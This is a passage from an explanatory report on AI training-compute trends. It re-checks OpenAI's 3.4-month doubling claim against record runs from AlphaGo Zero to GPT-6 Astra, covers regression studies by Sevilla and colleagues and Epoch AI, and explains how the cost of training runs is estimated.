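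AlphaStar learned in a league, a pool of agents (versions of the program) that played against one another. DeepMind announced that the league had run for 14 days, "using 16 TPUs for each agent". The early estimate assumed that 600 agents each used 16 TPUs for all 14 days, and that the TPUs ran at half their rated speed of 420 trillion operations a second. Lyzhov thought this misread the announcement, because the agents had not all trained at once. New agents branched off from existing ones during the fortnight, and the older ones stayed in the league only as fixed opponents. If the agents had trained one after another, the same inputs would give 4 × 10^21 FLOP, 1/600 of the early estimate.

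Lyzhov instead relied on DeepMind's October 2019 paper about an upgraded AlphaStar. Twelve agents each trained on 32 TPUs for 44 days, which comes to 2 × 10^23 operations at a third of the rated speed. A reader then pointed out that the rated speed Lyzhov used, 420 trillion operations a second, is for a board of four TPU chips, whereas DeepMind had counted single chips. The reader's corrected figure was 6 × 10^22, although dividing Lyzhov's by four gives 5 × 10^22. Epoch AI now lists 1.1 × 10^23, which would require the same chips to run at about 70 per cent of their rated speed.

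The highest of these estimates is 40 times the reader's corrected one. It is the only one that puts AlphaStar near the 3.4-month line, and it depends on the least plausible reading of DeepMind's sentence. The others put AlphaStar at about AlphaGo Zero's level or below it, although the line had risen 140-fold in the two years between the two systems.

### Whether GPT-3 was larger than AlphaGo Zero

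GPT-3's training compute is well established because OpenAI published the figures needed to calculate it. For language models of this type, training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the words and word fragments the model trains on). GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. That is slightly less than twice the 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero on OpenAI's chart.

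But AlphaGo Zero's compute is much less certain. An early version of the database that became Epoch AI's ranked it as the largest run until August 2021, ahead of GPT-3, which means that its figure was about twice OpenAI's. DeepMind's paper contains enough to check this. AlphaGo Zero's larger network had about 80 layers, and each layer applied 256 filters at each of the 361 points of a Go board. One evaluation of a position takes

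2 × 361 × 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 × 80,

or about 34 billion operations. The program evaluated 1,600 positions before each move and played 29 million games. At 211 moves a game, self-play comes to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. On this count GPT-3 did not set a record at all, and in 2020 AlphaGo Zero was still the largest known run, by a few per cent. OpenAI did not publish its working for AlphaGo Zero, so the source of the difference is unclear, but a factor of two is within the accuracy of 2 to 3 that it claimed.

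The figure in Epoch AI's current table is 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 250 times lower than OpenAI's. There is no explanation in the table, but details in the same paper suggest one. DeepMind updated the network with 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions each. Training on a position takes about three times as much compute as evaluating it, so the updates alone come to 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI now appears to leave out self-play, as it seems to do for AlphaZero.

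A participant in a Computer-Go mailing list discussion called *Zero performance* estimated that DeepMind used more than 1,500 TPUs to play AlphaGo Zero's training games and only 64 GPUs to train the network on them. If self-play doesn't count, AlphaGo Zero was not a record run even in 2017, because Google's Neural Machine Translation system had used ten times as much compute a year earlier. The largest run on OpenAI's chart would then be the translation system at 79 petaflop/s-days, about 24 times smaller than the 1,860 listed for AlphaGo Zero. The comparisons that follow count self-play and use the 1,860 figure, as OpenAI did when it fitted the 3.4-month line.

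On all of these counts except the early reading of AlphaStar, no run was clearly larger than AlphaGo Zero until the second half of 2021. Jurassic-1-Jumbo, a language model that the Israeli company AI21 Labs released in August, used 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, barely more than the higher estimate for AlphaGo Zero. Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced on 11 October, used 8.6 × 10^23, which is 5.4 times OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero and 2.6 times the higher one. (Epoch AI lists an even larger run five weeks earlier, Google's FLAN at 2.0 × 10^24. But it lists only 3.6 × 10^23 for LaMDA, which Google built on the same base model, and the two figures are hard to reconcile.) By OpenAI's figure, the four years from AlphaGo Zero to Megatron-Turing NLG saw about two and a half doublings, compared with fourteen on the 3.4-month line.

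### How far the records fell behind

The table starts from AlphaGo Zero's 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in October 2017, doubles it every 3.4 months until each later run appeared, and compares the result with that run's estimated compute. Moving a date by one month changes the shortfall by 23 per cent, so only the first digit or so is meaningful. The last column measures the shortfall from a lower starting point.

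| Run | Date | Line from AlphaGo Zero (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Shortfall from that line | Shortfall from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9.5 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 300 times | 25 times |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 3,200 times | 260 times |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 8.9 × 10^28 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4,200 times | 350 times |
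| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 2.6 × 10^31 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 52,000 times | 4,300 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 4.3 × 10^32 | nearly 10^27 | 430,000 times | 36,000 times |

Lyzhov wrote that staying on the trend in April 2021 would take a run roughly 100 times larger than GPT-3. The line from AlphaGo Zero gives 300 times at GPT-3's publication and 2,400 times by April 2021. Most of this apparent conflict comes from Lyzhov's lower starting point. Lyzhov was working from OpenAI's chart and presumably measured the gap from the line drawn through all the systems, which was far below AlphaGo Zero. A least-squares line through the twelve systems with published estimates passes through about 155 petaflop/s-days in October 2017, a twelfth of what AlphaGo Zero used. If that line kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would reach 200 times GPT-3's compute in April 2021. The remaining factor of two could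 easily come from reading a logarithmic chart by eye.

The fitted line is the fairer test of the trend, since a forecaster in 2018 had no reason to treat the highest point as typical. The line from AlphaGo Zero is closer to what Carey did, because he started from the cost of the largest run. By 2020, the largest run was below both lines by a factor of at least 25.

By 2026 no one could build enough computing capacity to match the 3.4-month line. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At a third of their rated speed, those chips would need about 60,000 years to perform the 4.3 × 10^32 operations that the line projects for a 2026 training run.

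The 3.4-month line, drawn from AlphaGo Zero, had reached GPT-4's compute by October 2019, three and a half years before GPT-4 appeared. The line passed 10^26 FLOP in June 2020. Epoch AI identifies Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above that level. The largest run with a widely reported estimate in 2026 is about the size that Carey projected for 2022.

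### Records in 2025 and 2026

Grok 3 used 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute, about seven times as much as the previous record holder, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra of December 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 followed ten days later with 2.1 × 10^26, and in July 2025 xAI raised the record to 5.0 × 10^26 with Grok 4. The record then barely moved for more than a year. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

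*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports that companies were instead putting much of their compute into experiments to find better training methods. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic argued that a company needs those experiments to be sure its algorithms are right before it commits to a long and expensive run. Grok 4 also gave competitors little reason to hurry. It had trained on more data than any other model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and some observers suspected that it lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

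Training compute covers only the final run, so it excludes this experimental work. A company could double its total use of compute every few months without setting a record. Developers also now train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a problem and learns from their scores. The model generates its own training data, as AlphaGo Zero did through self-play, and an estimate of training compute can again include that work or leave it out.

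OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The New York Times put its training at nearly 10^27 operations, more than 50 million times what GPT-1 took in 2018. All the article's figures are estimates, because the large AI companies do not give details of their training, according to an Italian version, Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026). Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) attributes the estimates to Epoch AI. In late September, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run.

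The few public facts about Astra's training are consistent with the estimate. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes Brockman, now OpenAI's president, as saying that this was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. Huang, the head of Nvidia, said they were Blackwell chips. Each can perform at most about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 per cent of that maximum. At that rate, 100,000 chips would take three to five months to perform 10^27 operations, a believable length for a major run. But OpenAI has not said how long training took, and a run half as long would halve the estimate. One online commenter has guessed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 used about 1.3 × 10^27 operations.

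Estimates for other closed models have weaker support. GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 comes from second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Epoch AI classes it as speculative, which means a 90 per cent interval from 31 times lower to 31 times higher. Where there are no such reports, Epoch AI fits curves relating compute to standard test scores for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that would match the closed model's scores. Its figure for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, 1.6 × 10^25, comes from this method. The method can go wrong because a developer with better algorithms can get the same scores with less compute, so Epoch AI tries to compare only models of similar efficiency. Its table has no figure for GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

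Even a large error in the compute estimates would not put these runs back on the 3.4-month line. If GPT-4 had used 31 times Epoch AI's estimate, it would still have fallen below the line from AlphaGo Zero by a factor of 140 and below the fitted line by a factor of 11. Errors matter more for the pace of growth since 2020. From GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, the compute used in the largest run grew about 3,200-fold in 75 months, doubling every six and a half months. An error of a factor of four in Astra's compute would change that doubling time to between five and a half and eight months.

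### What record runs cannot show

Records are rare, so any growth rate calculated from them depends heavily on which two runs it connects. From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-6 Astra the doubling time is about eight and a half months. From Megatron-Turing NLG to GPT-4 it is 3.7 months, almost as fast as OpenAI's original trend, and from Grok 4 to Astra it is about 14 months. Based on at most a few points, a chart ending in March 2023 could have suggested that the old trend had resumed, though from a much lower level, and one ending in the summer of 2026 could have suggested another stall.

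The stall after 2017 has the same weakness, because it depends on a single project. In the early database, AlphaGo Master, the Go program that preceded AlphaGo Zero, had used 22 times as much compute as anything before it, and AlphaGo Zero used twice that within the year. Few other developers were prepared to spend on that scale at the time, and self-play makes it unusually easy to use thousands of chips at once, because each game can run on its own machine. It is reasonable to treat the AlphaGo systems as exceptions to whatever trend existed.

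Without them, the record in 2016 belongs to Google's Neural Machine Translation system, at 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP. ResNeXt-101 raised it only slightly in May 2018, and it was still close to 10^22 in September 2019. Six weeks later AlphaStar took it to 1.1 × 10^23, and GPT-3 nearly tripled that the following May. On this list compute doubled about every eight months from 2016 to 2020. There was still a pause, but it began a year before AlphaGo Zero and ended in 2019, and the figure for the translation system, which OpenAI considered uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, largely determines how flat it looks. Removing the AlphaGo systems therefore changes the date of the slowdown a good deal more than it changes the verdict on the 3.4-month line. (Regressions on larger datasets are also sensitive to these systems.)

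Undisclosed runs are harder to allow for, since a company could have secretly trained a model larger than GPT-3 in 2019 or 2020. A run three times GPT-3's size would have shifted the date of the next record and changed the doubling times above. It would still have fallen well short of the 3.4-month trend, which by the time GPT-3 appeared required a run at least 25 times larger than GPT-3's.

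## When growth slowed, according to larger datasets

Record runs are too rare to show when growth slowed or by how much. A regression on a hundred or more models can do better, although most of those models were never among the largest. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 systems published between 1952 and 2022, about three times as many as any earlier dataset. They found that training compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022. (An earlier version of the dataset, with 57 systems, had given 6.2 months for 2012 to mid-2021.)

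Compute in the larger datasets was estimated with the same two methods OpenAI used, so the methods cannot explain why these datasets show slower growth than a 3.4-month doubling. Growth may really have slowed after 2017, but the slower figure could also come from including smaller systems, how outliers were treated, or which years were chosen.

### The systems in the 2022 dataset

To qualify, a system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and improve on the best previous result. It also had to have more than 1,000 citations, be historically important, make an especially important advance or have a notable practical use. Sevilla and colleagues chose papers from 2020 onward by judgement, because these were too recent to have collected many citations. Unlike OpenAI, they did not require heavy compute use, so their trend line runs through the middle of the field's best-known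 work, well below the largest training runs.

To treat the largest systems separately, Sevilla and colleagues scored each system by its distance from its contemporaries:

Z = (log C − m) / s

Here C is the system's training compute, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of log C among systems published within a year and a half of it. (A table in the paper gives the window as two years.) They removed the five systems with Z below −2, most of them from areas then new to machine learning, such as poker and the card game Hanabi. Among systems published from the end of 2015 on, they called those with a Z of at least 0.76 large-scale and the rest regular-scale. AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 count as large-scale. They chose the threshold to reproduce the set of large systems they had first picked out by eye.

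A threshold of 0.76 is low enough to find a "large-scale" group even in data that follow a single trend, so the sorting is not evidence that two groups exist. On a bell curve, 22 per cent of values lie at least that far above the mean, and 19 of the 79 systems from 2016 to 2022, or 24 per cent, exceeded the threshold. Sevilla and colleagues were not confident in the distinction either, and listed 13 systems, including OpenAI Five and DALL-E, that could reasonably go in either group. When they lowered the threshold to 0.54, the large-scale group grew from 20 systems to 32, but its doubling time rose only from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

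They measured uncertainty with a bootstrap, drawing a random sample of the systems, allowing repeats, and fitting the line again, 1,000 times. In each round they also multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between a half and two, which is roughly how far OpenAI's two estimation methods disagree. The interval is the middle 95 per cent of the results, which for 2012 to 2022 runs from 4.9 to 6.7 months. The whole difference from 3.4 is therefore very unlikely to be due to which systems happened to be included.

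Training compute for regular-scale systems also doubled every 5.7 months. For large-scale systems, counted from September 2015, doubling took 9.9 months, with an interval of 7.7 to 17.1. A system counts as large-scale only in comparison with others from around the same time, so the large-scale group can grow more slowly than the rest only if the gap between the two groups narrows. The 9.9-month figure therefore reflects ordinary systems catching up with the largest at least as much as a slowdown among the largest.

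### OpenAI's years, measured again

Sevilla and colleagues then fitted trends separately to the systems from AlexNet to AlphaZero, the period OpenAI's chart covers, and to the systems after that. The table gives the doubling times in months, with 95 per cent intervals. The large-scale systems in the first and last rows start in September 2015.

| Period | All systems | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
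|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) | 4.5 (3.2–7.8) | 3.0 (2.1–3.5) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 (3.3–7.1) | 4.2 (3.1–6.0) | 8.7 (5.4–14.6) |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 (4.9–6.8) | 5.7 (5.0–6.8) | 10.7 (7.8–27.2) |

With 31 systems instead of 15, the doubling time for the years OpenAI studied is 3.7 months, close to the original 3.4, so OpenAI's selection of systems was not badly skewed. However, the interval around 3.7 extends to 6.2 months and overlaps almost entirely with the interval for the later years, so the full set of systems is not enough to conclude with confidence that growth had slowed.

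Sevilla and colleagues offered two interpretations. In the first, training compute followed a single trend, doubling about every four months until the end of 2017 and about every five months afterwards. In the second, very large models split off from the main trend in late 2015 and formed a new one, and OpenAI's fifteen points mixed the two. Under this interpretation, compute for regular-scale systems grew at much the same rate before and after 2017, and the steep slope on OpenAI's chart came from the move up to the new trend.

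They preferred the second reading partly because it better predicts what happened after 2017, when, as Lyzhov had found, the single trend did not continue. They also thought a drastic change in funding explained the large models, since companies had become willing to spend far more on a few flagship projects than earlier budgets suggested.

The second reading, with two separate trends, still involves a slowdown. The doubling time for large-scale systems rose from 3.0 months to 8.7, and the confidence intervals for the two figures do not overlap. This reading places the slowdown in the largest projects, which OpenAI had set out to measure, rather than in the field as a whole. The 3.0-month figure is based on only seven systems, however, all from the two years when large-scale systems were separating from the rest of the field.

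In the same table, training compute for all systems together doubled every 3.7 months in the first period and every 4.5 in the second, yet every 5.7 over the whole. The overall trend can be slower than both halves only if the fitted line for the second period starts below where the first one ended. In Sevilla and colleagues' fitted values, the first line ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, some 20 times lower. For regular-scale systems the drop is about fivefold.

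The trend falls 20-fold in a month, although the best-known systems did not shrink that much. Part of the drop probably comes from the dataset, which has 31 systems from the 63 months up to AlphaZero and 62 from the 50 months after it, so the later period includes more small projects. Another part comes from the very large projects clustered at the end of the first period, which pulled its trend line upward. The six-month doubling time therefore combines two periods of faster growth with a fall between them.

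Sevilla and colleagues also fitted the record runs alone, while warning that outliers dominate such fits. With AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero left out, records doubled every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016 and every 7.5 months from 2016 to 2022. Between the two periods, around September 2015, they jumped. The first line ends at 3 × 10^18 FLOP and the second begins at 10^21, about 300 times higher. (With the two AlphaGo systems included, the later doubling time is 8.5 months in the paper's table and a year in its text.)

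These rates are rough because the first period has only seven records and the second only nine. They fit the reading of OpenAI's chart as a moderate trend followed by a jump, since the chart covers the whole jump and almost nothing after it. If this reading is right, a single move to larger budgets ended in 2017, and the underlying growth hardly changed.

### A kink around January 2018

In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, compared with 98 in the 2022 paper. It also replaced the Z-score test with a simpler rule that counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest when it came out. Overall growth stays between 5.2 and 5.4 times a year with any cut-off from five to twenty.

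The table converts Epoch AI's growth rates into doubling times. The ranges are 90 per cent intervals. (One summary table in the report gives the interval for language models after 2020 as 80 per cent.)

| Models | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 5.9 (5.5–6.4) |
| Frontier | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9 times | 4.3 (4.0–4.7) |
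| Frontier | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 5.0 (4.8–5.2) |
| Frontier, after the kink, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times | 5.8 (5.2–6.5) |
| Frontier, after the kink, with them | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3 times | 7.0 (5.9–8.1) |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times | 3.7 (3.3–4.2) |
| Ten largest language models, after the kink | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times | 5.2 (4.2–7.4) |

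A kinked fit lets the growth rate change once. Epoch AI tried the possible dates for the change, requiring at least ten models on each side, and kept the one that fitted best. A kinked line will always pass closer to the data than a straight one, because it has two more numbers to adjust, the date and the second slope. To allow for this, Epoch AI compared the fits by the Bayesian information criterion,

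BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

where k is the number of adjustable quantities, n is the number of models and L is the likelihood, which is how probable the data are under the fitted line. A lower score is better, and each extra quantity raises it by ln(n).

For frontier models without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the straight line scores 222.4 and the kinked line 201.5. A common rule of thumb treats a difference of more than five as strong evidence, and this one is 21. The kinked line also scored better in all 1,000 bootstrap samples. The best date for the kink is January 2018, four months before OpenAI published its post, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. (Epoch AI calls this an 80 per cent interval in its text and a 90 per cent interval in its table.)

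The same test showed no kink for notable models as a whole. The straight line scored 1,351.9 and the kinked line 1,358.1 (lower is better), and in the kinked version growth speeds up after 2018. A smoothly accelerating curve fit no better. The slowdown is therefore confined to the largest models. Their training compute grew faster than the rest of the field's before 2018, and since then both have grown about fourfold a year.

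The score may overstate the evidence for the kink, because the criterion treats every model as independent evidence and many are closely related. Epoch AI's current table lists Google's PaLM of April 2022 and three more models built on it within seven months, all with about the same training compute. Epoch AI also ran a tenfold cross-validation, which holds out each tenth of the models in turn, fits the line to the rest and measures its error on the held-out tenth. Without the two AlphaGo systems, the kink reduced the average squared error only from 0.53 to 0.51. The data strongly favour a change of slope, but including it barely improves predictions for individual models.

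The test also cannot distinguish a bend in the trend from a sudden jump. Epoch AI tried a third version, in which the line can break in 2018 and restart at a different level. With the AlphaGo systems included, this version scores best, at 195.1 against 201.4 for the kinked line. Without them, it scores slightly worse than the kinked line, at 203.2 against 201.5, but the difference is too small to mean much.

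In the stepped version without AlphaGo, compute grows by a factor of 4.8 a year after the break, doubling every 5.3 months. The interval of 3.8 to 6.0 includes the factor of 5.3 a year for the whole period. This is consistent with a one-off setback around 2018, after which growth continued at nearly the same rate, as is the drop that appears when the 2022 dataset is split at the end of 2017. The distinction matters to forecasters because a one-off setback delays every later model by the same amount, while a lower growth rate makes the delay longer with each model.

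The size of the slowdown also depends on whether the fit includes the AlphaGo systems. They were the largest models in the data almost exactly when the trend broke, so including them makes the line steeper before 2018 and flatter afterwards. Epoch AI left them out of its preferred fit because most of their compute went into self-play. Its current table appears to exclude self-play, and neither AlphaGo system stands out in it, so the choice matters little there.

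Lohn's *Scaling AI* (2023) had found a slowdown using a different definition of a frontier model. He took from the same database the models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the previous record holder, and a kinked line fitted them far better than a straight one, with a BIC difference of 32. Using the Akaike information criterion, he put the chance that the straight line was better at one in fifty million. Epoch AI dates the slowdown in his data to around 2017 and considers his selection more sensitive to outliers than its own. The agreement between the two analyses shows that the result does not depend much on the definition of a frontier model, but it does not confirm the compute estimates, because both analyses use the same database.

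### Language models before and after 2020

Training compute for language models kept growing at close to OpenAI's rate for longer. For notable language models published since the Transformer in June 2017, it grew 9.5-fold a year, doubling every 3.7 months, with an interval of 3.3 to 4.2 months that includes OpenAI's 3.4. Someone who followed only language models through 2018 and 2019 could reasonably have thought the trend was continuing.

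Language models could grow this fast because they started small. GPT-1 used 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP in June 2018, less than a four-hundredth of the compute used by the largest image classifier of that spring. Epoch AI fitted a kinked line to the training compute of the ten largest language models at each date and placed the change in mid-2020, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021. Growth then slowed to 5.0 times a year, similar to that of other frontier models. The slowdown came at about the time GPT-3 made language models the largest models of any kind, so they no longer had larger models to catch up with.

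Compute growth also slowed across OpenAI's own GPT series. Lohn noted that about 250 days separated GPT-1 and GPT-2, about 500 separated GPT-2 and GPT-3, and about 1,000 separated GPT-3 and GPT-4, and took the lengthening gaps as a sign of a slowdown. On Epoch AI's estimates, training compute rose about 100-fold, 160-fold and 70-fold over those intervals, so the doubling time went from 1.3 months to 2.1 and then to 5.5. The first two steps were faster than OpenAI's 2018 trend, and the third was close to the rate of other frontier models.

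Other selections of models agree with the later rate. Epoch AI's fits for the largest models of three companies give doubling times of 5.0 months for OpenAI, 5.2 for Google DeepMind and 4.2 for Meta AI, all with wide intervals. Only OpenAI's five flagship GPT models are near the old trend, with compute growing 10.9 times a year, or doubling every 3.5 months. Epoch AI considers that figure very noisy, with an interval of 4 to 63 times a year.

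### How much of the change was a real slowdown

Growth may not have slowed for notable models as a whole. A single straight line from 2010 to 2024 describes them about as well as anything more complicated, and the interval around the 3.7-month doubling time for the years OpenAI covered is wide enough to include the long-run rate. The 2022 dataset gives a doubling time of 5.7 months rather than 3.4. Measured in doublings a year, adding systems over the same years accounts for a fifth of that change (3.5 to 3.2), and extending the period to 2022 accounts for the rest (3.2 to 2.1). The effect of extending the period is not necessarily all slower growth, because half of it comes from the drop between the two periods, which may reflect little more than which systems got into the dataset.

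OpenAI's claim was about the largest runs, so frontier models are the better comparison, and their growth did slow. The size of the slowdown depends on the earlier growth rate, but Epoch AI's tables give the rate only after the kink. The earlier rate can be worked out from the two published ones, because a straight-line fit is roughly a weighted average of the growth before and after a kink. If the models were spread evenly over time, the fit to June 2020 implies growth of about 7.5 times a year before 2018 (a doubling time of 4.1 months), and the fit to May 2024 implies about 6.3 times (4.5 months).

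On this rough calculation, the frontier was doubling every four months or slightly more when OpenAI reported 3.4, and every 5.8 months later. OpenAI's figure is equivalent to 3.5 doublings a year, and the later one to 2.1. Roughly half of that difference comes from measuring the frontier with more models and without the AlphaGo outliers, and the other half is a real slowdown. If the AlphaGo systems are included, the later doubling time is 7.0 months and the real slowdown accounts for closer to two thirds of the difference. If growth dropped once in 2018 and then resumed, the lasting change in the rate was smaller than either figure suggests.

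Epoch AI's present data show that the training compute of frontier models grew 6.9 times a year from 2010 to June 2020, just after GPT-3, which is a doubling time of 4.3 months. The interval for that rate, 5.9 to 8.0, excludes OpenAI's 11.5 times and even its rounded tenfold. Part of the error in extending the 3.4-month trend therefore came from the estimate itself rather than from later events. A forecaster who extended the average for notable models, which had grown only 3.2 times a year up to that date, would have underestimated growth.

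The 2022 estimate for large-scale models also looks weaker in hindsight. That paper's fit put a typical large-scale model at 8 × 10^23 FLOP in early 2022, with compute doubling every 9.9 months, which gives about 4 × 10^24 by December 2023. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced that month, used 5 × 10^25. A record holder should be above the trend for typical large models, but the gap grew from a factor of about three for PaLM, the record holder in April 2022, to about 13 for Gemini. Epoch AI later applied the old Z-score definition of large-scale models to its larger dataset and found that compute grew 3.7 times a year from 2010 to 2024, doubling every 6.4 months. The 9.9-month estimate mostly reflected the position of the AlphaGo systems in a short series.

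### Rates published in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, updated in September 2025, reported that training compute for notable models doubles "roughly every six months", based on 428 models released since 2010. Epoch AI gives the growth rate as 4.4 times a year in its summary and 4.7 times in its regression table, with an interval of 4.3 to 5.2. These rates correspond to doubling times of 5.6 and 5.4 months, both slightly shorter than six.

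The published growth rate is faster for the largest language models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in late 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, based on the five largest models at each date. A summary of Epoch AI's findings from earlier in the year gave a 90 per cent interval of four to six times a year, or a doubling every 6.0 to 4.6 months. Growth has also been steady enough to be useful for forecasting. In 2024 Epoch AI tested this by projecting forward from GPT-3 at four and at five times a year. The projections for March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, were 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. For December 2023 they were 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25, compared with 5 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra.

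Grok 4 also fell between the lines. Its estimate is 5.0 × 10^26, and by July 2025 the slower line had reached 3.8 × 10^26 and the faster 1.2 × 10^27. GPT-6 Astra is the first record holder since GPT-4 to fall below both. The published estimate for Astra is just under 10^27, and by September 2026 the slower line had reached 1.9 × 10^27 and the faster 7.5 × 10^27. Astra is below the slower line by only a factor of two, about the error to expect in an estimate for a closed model, so it would be rash to call this a second slowdown.

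A slowdown may take time to appear in the fits. Many recent models from the leading companies have no compute estimate, so the fifth-largest model in Epoch AI's table up to September 2025 is still Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023. A rate for the period since 2020 also averages over six years and mostly reflects 2020 to 2023. Record training compute doubled every six and a half months from GPT-3 to Astra, a little more slowly than the fitted lines, partly because GPT-3 used much more compute than its contemporaries, which makes the starting point high. Six months is a fair summary of all these figures, which range from about five months to nearly seven.

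Growth may not continue at this rate, because the supply of AI chips is growing more slowly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is a doubling every nine months. Longer training runs make up part of the difference. Epoch AI found that the time spent training frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If total training compute grows fivefold a year, the computing power in use during a run must still grow about 3.6-fold a year. That is faster than the supply of new chips, so the largest runs take up a growing share of it.

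Both of these sources of growth have limits. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and that frontier models will reach that length around 2027 (interval 2025 to 2029). After that, fivefold annual growth would require the largest run to double its share of new computing power every year. Leading laboratories have been able to expand because they still use a minority of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI expects them to take a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend on how fast the industry can make chips. If training runs then grew only as fast as chip sales do now, their compute would double every nine months, a bigger slowdown than the one in 2018.

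## What training runs cost, and whether cost caused the slowdown

Carey expected rising costs to end the 3.4-month trend by the early 2020s, or some years later if a government paid. The largest runs fell below the trend sooner, around January 2018. Cost could still explain the slowdown if developers reached their budget limits much earlier than he assumed. Whether they did depends on what the largest runs cost at the time and how much more their developers could have spent.

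### Three prices for one run

Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run, so researchers estimate it from the hardware. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) does this for 41 frontier models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023. It calculates the cost of buying the hardware, how much of the hardware's value the run used up, and what renting the same chips would have cost.

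To estimate the purchase price of the hardware, Cottier and colleagues start with the price of one chip, add about 65 per cent for the rest of the server, then add another 23 per cent for the network that connects the servers. An Nvidia A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020, or about $30,000 with its share of the server and network. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 of them, according to Epoch AI, so the hardware cost roughly $760 million. Cottier and colleagues put it at $800 million.

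A cluster keeps most of its value when a run ends, so the amortized cost charges the run only for the value that the chips lose while it lasts. Chips lose value mainly because better ones come out. Cottier and colleagues assumed a loss of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the rate at which graphics cards improve per dollar, which leaves a chip with 72 per cent of its price after one year. The formulas are

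V = P / 10^(0.14 t)

cost = V × (h / 8,760) × 0.32

P is the installed price of a chip, t is the number of years between the chip's release and the start of the run, and V is the chip's value when the run starts. The number of chip-hours, h, is the number of chips times the hours they ran. A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 (0.14 × ln 10) is roughly the share of its value that a chip loses in a year. The second formula is an approximation that works well for runs of a few months.

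GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, when the A100 was about two years old. By the first formula, the $800 million cluster was worth about $460 million when the run began. If the run took three months, it used up 8 per cent of that value, or $37 million. Adding electricity, which averages 9 per cent of the total across the 41 models, gives about the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues report.

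The rental price is the number of chip-hours multiplied by a cloud company's hourly rate. Cottier and colleagues used the rate for a three-year commitment, because large customers negotiate discounts on the public price. Even at this rate, the rental prices were on average about twice as high as the amortized costs. A cloud company's rate has to cover its buildings, idle chips and profit, and a developer that owns its chips avoids some of this.

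For GPT-4, the purchase price is 20 times the amortized cost. Someone has to raise the purchase price before training can start, so it affects who can afford a run. The amortized cost is the better guide to whether a run is worth doing, because the same chips will also train other models or serve customers. A longer run raises the amortized cost and the rental price but leaves the purchase price unchanged.

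Carey's $10 million estimate for AlphaGo Zero was based on both the purchase price and the rental price of the chips. In the first version of their paper, Cottier and colleagues put the amortized cost of the same run at $600,000, which still made it the most expensive of 2017. Most of the gap comes from the difference in method. The $35 million estimate for AlphaGo Zero's larger network assumes 5.4 million TPU-hours at $6.50 each. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a TPU costs Google about $5,000 to produce, or $10,000 installed, so it loses about 37 cents of value an hour when new and half that after two years. At those rates the run cost Google $1 million to $2 million. Carey had guessed that renting the chips cost ten times what they cost Google, but on these figures the ratio was closer to 20 or 30.

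All three prices leave out the experiments and the staff. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a developer uses 1.2 to 4 times as much compute over a whole project as in the final run, with a median of 2.2. For GPT-4, the amortized hardware cost of the whole project was $90 million. Staff pay, including shares in the company, made up 29 to 49 per cent of the total cost for the four models they studied in this way.

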